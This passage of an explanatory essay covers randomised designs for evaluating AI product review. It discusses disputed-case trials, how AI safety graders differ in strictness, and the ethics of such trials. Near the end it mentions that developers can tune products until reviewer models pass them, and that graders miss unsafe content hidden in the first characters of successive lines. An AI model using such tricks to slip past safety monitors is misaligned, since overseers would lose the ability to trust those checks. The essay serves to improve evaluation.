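Some computer science conferences compromise by assigning reviewers partly by expertise and partly at random. AAAI, a large AI conference, had 3,145 reviewers and 8,450 papers in 2022. Its software matched papers to reviewers' expertise but capped any reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper at 52%. A small privacy workshop used a 50% cap in 2021. The caps were meant to combat fraud, but in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer Review Assignment Strategies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues also used the randomness to estimate how other matching rules would have performed. Judging by reviewers' own reports of their expertise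 and confidence, the randomness made the matches only slightly worse.

The directory could likewise give its security specialist a 70% chance of getting each coding agent and its privacy lawyer a 30% chance. A researcher would then compare the two reviewers' coding agents with each other, as in a separate queue. This uneven draw provides 84% as much information as an even one (0.7 × 0.3 compared with 0.5 × 0.5). The log has to include the chances and the result of each draw.

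A blind second review goes a little further. Suppose the directory picks 200 of its 2,000 products at random and has the other reviewer judge them too, without seeing the first verdict. Only the first verdict counts. If the reviewers disagree about 40 products and the stricter reviewer is harsher on all 40, defiers are probably no more than about 1.5% of products (3 divided by 200). If the stricter reviewer is harsher on only 30 of the 40, the directory has a problem like that of the lawyer and the specialist. This check assumes that people work as carefully when their verdict doesn't count, and it doesn't measure incidents.

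In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau found 52 published studies that randomised part of a live peer review process at a journal, conference or funding agency. Many of the changes affected how reviewers or authors behaved but had little effect on the verdicts, which depended mainly on who the reviewers were and what they knew. If product review is similar, telling a lenient reviewer to be strict may achieve less than replacing that reviewer. Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. But none of these studies could observe a paper's true quality, so they show how to change decisions, not whether the decisions were right. A directory can get some evidence of whether its decisions were right by counting incidents afterwards.

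### Extra hours and coin flips

Red-teaming doesn't produce a verdict, but the directory could randomise its budget, assigning each product either 20 or 40 hours of testing and drawing testers for both from the same pool. Unlike the earlier comparison of two testers, this would separate the effect of hours from the effect of skill, because skill is the same on average in both groups. Any difference in incidents would then come from the extra 20 hours, whether they led to fixes, advice or a postponed launch. The comparison assumes that testers don't rush the long tests or squeeze more into the short ones. If the extra hours cut the incident rate from 6% to 4%, the directory would need about 3,700 products to detect the difference.

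Flipping a coin for borderline cases randomises the treatment itself. Each reviewer sorts products into those that clearly need a fix, those that clearly don't, and those that could go either way, then decides by coin flip whether to require a fix for each product in the last group. Because the same reviewer handles both sides of the comparison, differences between reviewers no longer matter, and the researcher doesn't need to assume monotonicity.

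The reviewer must commit to labelling a product borderline before the coin flip and must treat both groups alike afterwards. For example, a reviewer who disliked the result might undermine the comparison by phoning the developer to recommend the fix anyway. Reviewers also control how many products enter the experiment, and one who is uneasy about randomising can avoid it by never labelling anything borderline. Because only borderline products are randomised, the experiment can't show whether stricter review would help with products on which reviewers are confident and wrong.

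### Announced rules

None of these designs measures deterrence, because developers prepare without knowing whether they will get strict review. To measure it, the directory has to announce in advance which products will face strict rules. It might divide 4,000 products into 40 narrow categories of 100 and randomly choose 20 of the categories for strict review.

The cost is that products in one category tend to fail together, so they provide less information than independent ones. If k products have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

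effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.01, each category of 100 products is worth about 50. With 0.05, it is worth about 17.

The categories also have to be separate enough that a fix in one doesn't spread to another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is about trials of how access to AI changes what people can do, but its advice to match the unit of randomisation to the way effects spread applies here too. If agents built on one model share its flaws, the directory should randomly assign rules to whole families of agents.

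Alternating strict and lenient months would avoid the need for many categories, but developers could hold back their riskiest products until a lenient month. The directory could limit this by including only products that developers had registered before it drew the schedule.

It could also give each category its own dates for starting and ending strict review. That would show whether developers' preparation builds up over time and whether it continues after strict review ends. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines a similar choice for people who make decisions with an algorithm's help. Staggering the dates spreads participants over many schedules, leaving fewer to compare at any one time. With few participants, a simple split between always-strict and never-strict review may be better.

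### A fixed threshold instead of a lottery

Some organisations would rather not randomise anything. If the directory scores each product's risk from 0 to 100 and requires a fix at 60 or above, a researcher can compare products that scored just above 60 with those just below. This is a *regression discontinuity* design:

effect at the threshold = incident rate just above 60 − incident rate just below 60

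Shi's comparison of patients who arrived just before and just after midnight used this design. The design assumes that everything except the fix changes smoothly with the score, so a product scoring 61 is barely riskier than one scoring 59.

This assumption fails if people can manipulate the score. A developer who knows the formula can adjust a product until it scores 59, and a reviewer who wants the product fixed can round 59 up to 60. A cluster of products just below the threshold is a warning sign of this.

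The estimate also applies only at the threshold, and it is less precise than one from random assignment. Because risk rises with the score, the researcher has to fit a line on each side and compare where the lines meet the threshold. If scores are spread evenly, this doubles the standard error compared with randomising the same products. The advantage of using a threshold is that nobody has to defend a lottery, since each product's score determines its treatment.

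### Letting every reviewer judge every product

AI reviewers make it practical to collect several verdicts on the same product. Having two people examine all 2,000 products would double the directory's workload, but two AI models could each judge every product quickly. The directory would then see which products the models disagree about and could count compliers and defiers instead of inferring them.

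An experiment with AI reviewers would also need to randomise only the products on which the reviewers disagree. Suppose a strict model and a lenient one replace the two original reviewers and make the same decisions they did. Both models would require a fix for 800 products, and neither would for another 800. For the remaining 400, a coin flip would determine which model's verdict applies.

| Disputed products | Number | Incidents |
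|---|---|---|
| Strict verdict binds, fix required | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Lenient verdict binds, no fix | 200 | 12 (6%) |

The effect is again −5 percentage points, but the standard error is now

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The standard error was 5.1 points when the directory randomised the reviewer for every product. Randomising strictness itself narrows the 95% interval from between −15 and +5 points to between about −8.6 and −1.4. The chance of a significant result rises from about one in six to nearly four in five, and the number of products needed for 80% power falls from 16,300 to about 2,100.

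The improvement comes from leaving out the other 1,600 products, whose 96 or so incidents added only noise to the comparison.

Medical researchers already use this approach to compare diagnostic tests. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, explain that patients usually get the same treatment when two tests agree, so only patients with conflicting results can show which test is better to follow. Nobody knows beforehand how those patients will fare, which makes such a trial harder to plan. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* proposes a way to adjust the number of patients during the trial.

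The largest precedent may be MINDACT, a breast cancer trial with 6,693 patients, reported in *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021). Doctors assessed each patient's risk from ordinary clinical signs and from a genetic test. Patients whom both methods rated high-risk got chemotherapy, and those whom both rated low-risk didn't. When the methods disagreed, doctors followed one chosen at random. Among 1,497 patients with high clinical but low genetic risk, 92.0% of those assigned to chemotherapy were alive without distant spread of the cancer after eight years, compared with 89.4% of those assigned to no chemotherapy.

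Randomising disputes also solves the problem of the lawyer and the specialist, whose fixes looked harmful when a researcher compared their whole caseloads. If both reviewers judge every product, the directory can analyse the two kinds of dispute separately and would find that both sets of fixes help.

Staff may treat a product differently if they know it is disputed. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* raises the same concern about doctors and patients. Hot and colleagues describe an alternative in which every patient takes both tests but the doctor sees only one result, chosen at random. The directory could likewise show its own staff and the developer only the binding verdict, and keep the other sealed until the study ends.

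### How much AI reviewers differ

Recent measurements clearly show that AI safety graders differ in strictness, but many also differ in accuracy. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven graders on the same 35,508 answers four language models gave to Chinese prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The table shows five of the graders. The last column is calculated from the 7,040 answers labelled unsafe and the 28,003 labelled safe. Qwen3Guard appears twice because it can also mark an answer as doubtful.

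| Grader | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | All answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful counts as unsafe | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful counts as safe | 45% | 7% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |

PolyGuard is much stricter than YuFeng-XGuard but catches fewer unsafe answers. At least 1,400 unsafe answers must therefore be defiers, meaning that only the more lenient grader flagged them. If a company assigned answers to these two graders at random and blocked whatever they flagged, it would estimate from the usual ratio that blocking an answer raises the chance of an unsafe answer reaching a user by about 10 percentage points, which is absurd. With both graders' verdicts on every answer, the company would see this problem before running the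 study.

A better option is for the directory to use one model with two cut-offs, as in the two Qwen3Guard rows. There, the stricter setting also counts doubtful answers as unsafe, so it flags everything the lenient setting does, and monotonicity holds by construction. The directory's two settings would also produce the same written feedback, which removes one threat to exclusion.

These error rates come from unusually difficult material. Models produced most of the reference labels, and experts checked samples. Most graders, but not PolyGuard, agreed with the labels much more often on the original, undisguised prompts.

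Agreement also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), written for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, compared six models using a score where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On whether English answers were safe, agreement was 0.60 for violence and other overt harms but −0.04 for regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating someone's credit score. In the second group, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe while the other models mostly passed them. A directory of agents that handle money would probably have many such disputes. All six models were small or older by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may agree more.

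Some graders do match people well. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator judged whether 185 answers gave useful help with something harmful, and their agreement was 0.86 on a similar scale. The graders in all these studies judged individual prompts or answers, which is easier than reviewing a whole product.

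### Errors that AI reviewers share

A disputed-cases trial provides no information about a dangerous product that every model passes, because that product is never disputed. Such products may be common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a reasoning task unrelated to safety and found that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong on the same item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula used for product categories, nine such models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones.

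*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing models from different families, or prompting them in different styles, did not remove the shared errors. The directory could look for shared blind spots by having human testers check a random sample of the products that every model passed.

### What the instructions change

An AI reviewer consists of a model and its instructions, and small changes in the wording of those instructions can greatly change its verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a grading prompt with the same definition of harm and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the version, Claude labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of one model's answers harmful. The disagreement was concentrated in copyright cases, and the study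 doesn't show which wording was right.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that an organisation often can't set an AI reviewer's strictness just by asking. They gave 13 models altered safety policies, including one under which any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe. On one set of multilingual prompts, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. They followed the new policies more than twice as well when the task was to sort prompts into "1" and "2" with no mention of safety. The models therefore seem to have been able to apply the rules, but to have judged safety by what they learned in training instead.

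These results suggest that a prompt's wording can change a model's strictness unintentionally, and that asking a model to be more or less strict can fail. The directory should therefore test each version of the instructions on a trial set of products to measure how strict the resulting reviews are.

Instructions also affect AI red-teamers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote instructions from five real exercises to name one of three areas of harm at one of three levels of detail. One model followed all 45 versions to attack five target models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad area of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower area, and 17.3% when they also named a specific harm.

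Other features of the instructions had larger associations with attack success. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% with a definition of harm and 18.7% without one. It was also lower for medium-length instructions than for short or long ones. But only the area of harm and the level of detail varied by design. The examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so other differences between those texts could explain the gaps. Another limitation is that a single model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The main patterns reappeared when a frontier model wrote the attacks.

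In an experiment on red-teaming depth, the 20-hour and 40-hour groups therefore need identical instructions. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of more testing with the effect of different wording.

### New versions and developers who adapt

If a company updates its reviewer model halfway through a study, the directory in effect has a new reviewer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version in advance. If the directory has to change versions, it can run the new one on the old files to see which verdicts change, which is rarely possible with a new employee. It should still analyse the two periods separately.

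Developers may also tune their products to a reviewer they know. If anyone can run the reviewer model, a developer can keep revising a product's files and behaviour until the model passes it, without making the product safer. Such revisions could hide a lot from a reviewer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, none of the seven graders caught more than about a quarter of the unsafe content when it was spread over the first characters of successive lines.

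Drawing the reviewer from a pool after submission and keeping its instructions secret both make tuning harder. But a developer could tune to every model in the pool, and secret instructions make it harder for honest developers to learn what they must fix. If tuning succeeds against all the models, disputes will become rarer and the study will have fewer cases, even though the products are no safer.

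### Leaving safety to chance

In the disputed-cases trial, 200 products launch without a fix that one reviewer wanted. They have 12 incidents, and the fixes would have prevented 10 of them. Someone whose account an agent emptied could fairly ask why their protection depended on a coin flip.

One reply is that whether a marginal product got fixed already depended on chance. When the directory sent each product to one of two reviewers, 200 marginal products went unfixed because they were randomly assigned to the lenient one, and they also had 12 incidents. The trial causes no extra harm on average, and it shows much more clearly whether stricter review works. If the directory then requires fixes in every disputed case, it will prevent about 10 more incidents per 2,000 products.

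The reply has a weakness, though, because in the trial the directory has a written warning about each of those 200 products and has decided in advance not to act on it, whereas under the old system nobody knew which products they were. Sealing the losing verdict keeps the warning from staff, but the directory still chose not to read it.

A second reply is that the directory randomises only where reviewers disagree, so nobody knows which verdict is better. Medical ethics calls this uncertainty *equipoise* and requires it before a trial begins. But disagreement doesn't prove equipoise. When only the security specialist wants a fix, they may have seen a danger that the lawyer can't recognise. And when PolyGuard flags an answer that every other grader passes, it is most likely a false alarm. The directory shouldn't randomise the kinds of dispute where past records show who is usually right.

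The directory could also use random assignment only to add scrutiny, so that every product gets at least its normal review. This works well for extra hours of red-teaming, because nobody has issued a warning about the products that miss out. It works less well for fixes, because the comparison group still contains products that a second reviewer flagged. The directory also couldn't find out whether an existing requirement is useless, and the extra scrutiny can delay useful products.

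*Severity limits* would exclude from the lottery any product that could kill someone or cause irreversible losses. The directory would have to recognise these products in advance, which is hard when the danger depends on how people use them. The school weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun might have looked like an ordinary camera tool. The more products the directory excludes, the less the trial can show about serious harm.

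*Stopping rules* let independent monitors end a trial once one group is clearly doing worse. When incidents are rare, the evidence arrives late. If the directory's incidents came at a steady pace, the count halfway through the year would be 6 among unfixed products and 1 among fixed ones. If fixes made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 12% of the time, so a rule based on the usual 5% standard wouldn't stop the trial. By the end of the year, the count of 12 to 2 would easily meet that standard, but most of the harm would already have happened. A looser rule would stop more trials because of chance differences between the groups.

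Stopping a trial because there seems to be no effect also risks missing one that appears later. After five years, MINDACT's estimated benefit from chemotherapy was 1.5 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. After eight years, it was 2.6 points and statistically significant.

Consent is the hardest problem. Every patient in MINDACT agreed to take part. A developer can agree to randomised review as a condition of listing, and the directory can tell customers about it. But an agent can also harm people who have never heard of the directory, and no rule about disputes or stopping gives them a say.

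If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, deciding at random whether to apply a safeguard would be indefensible, because the first incident might be the catastrophe the safeguard was meant to prevent. Randomly adding tests to the normal review would still be acceptable, but there are too few such models to learn much from it.
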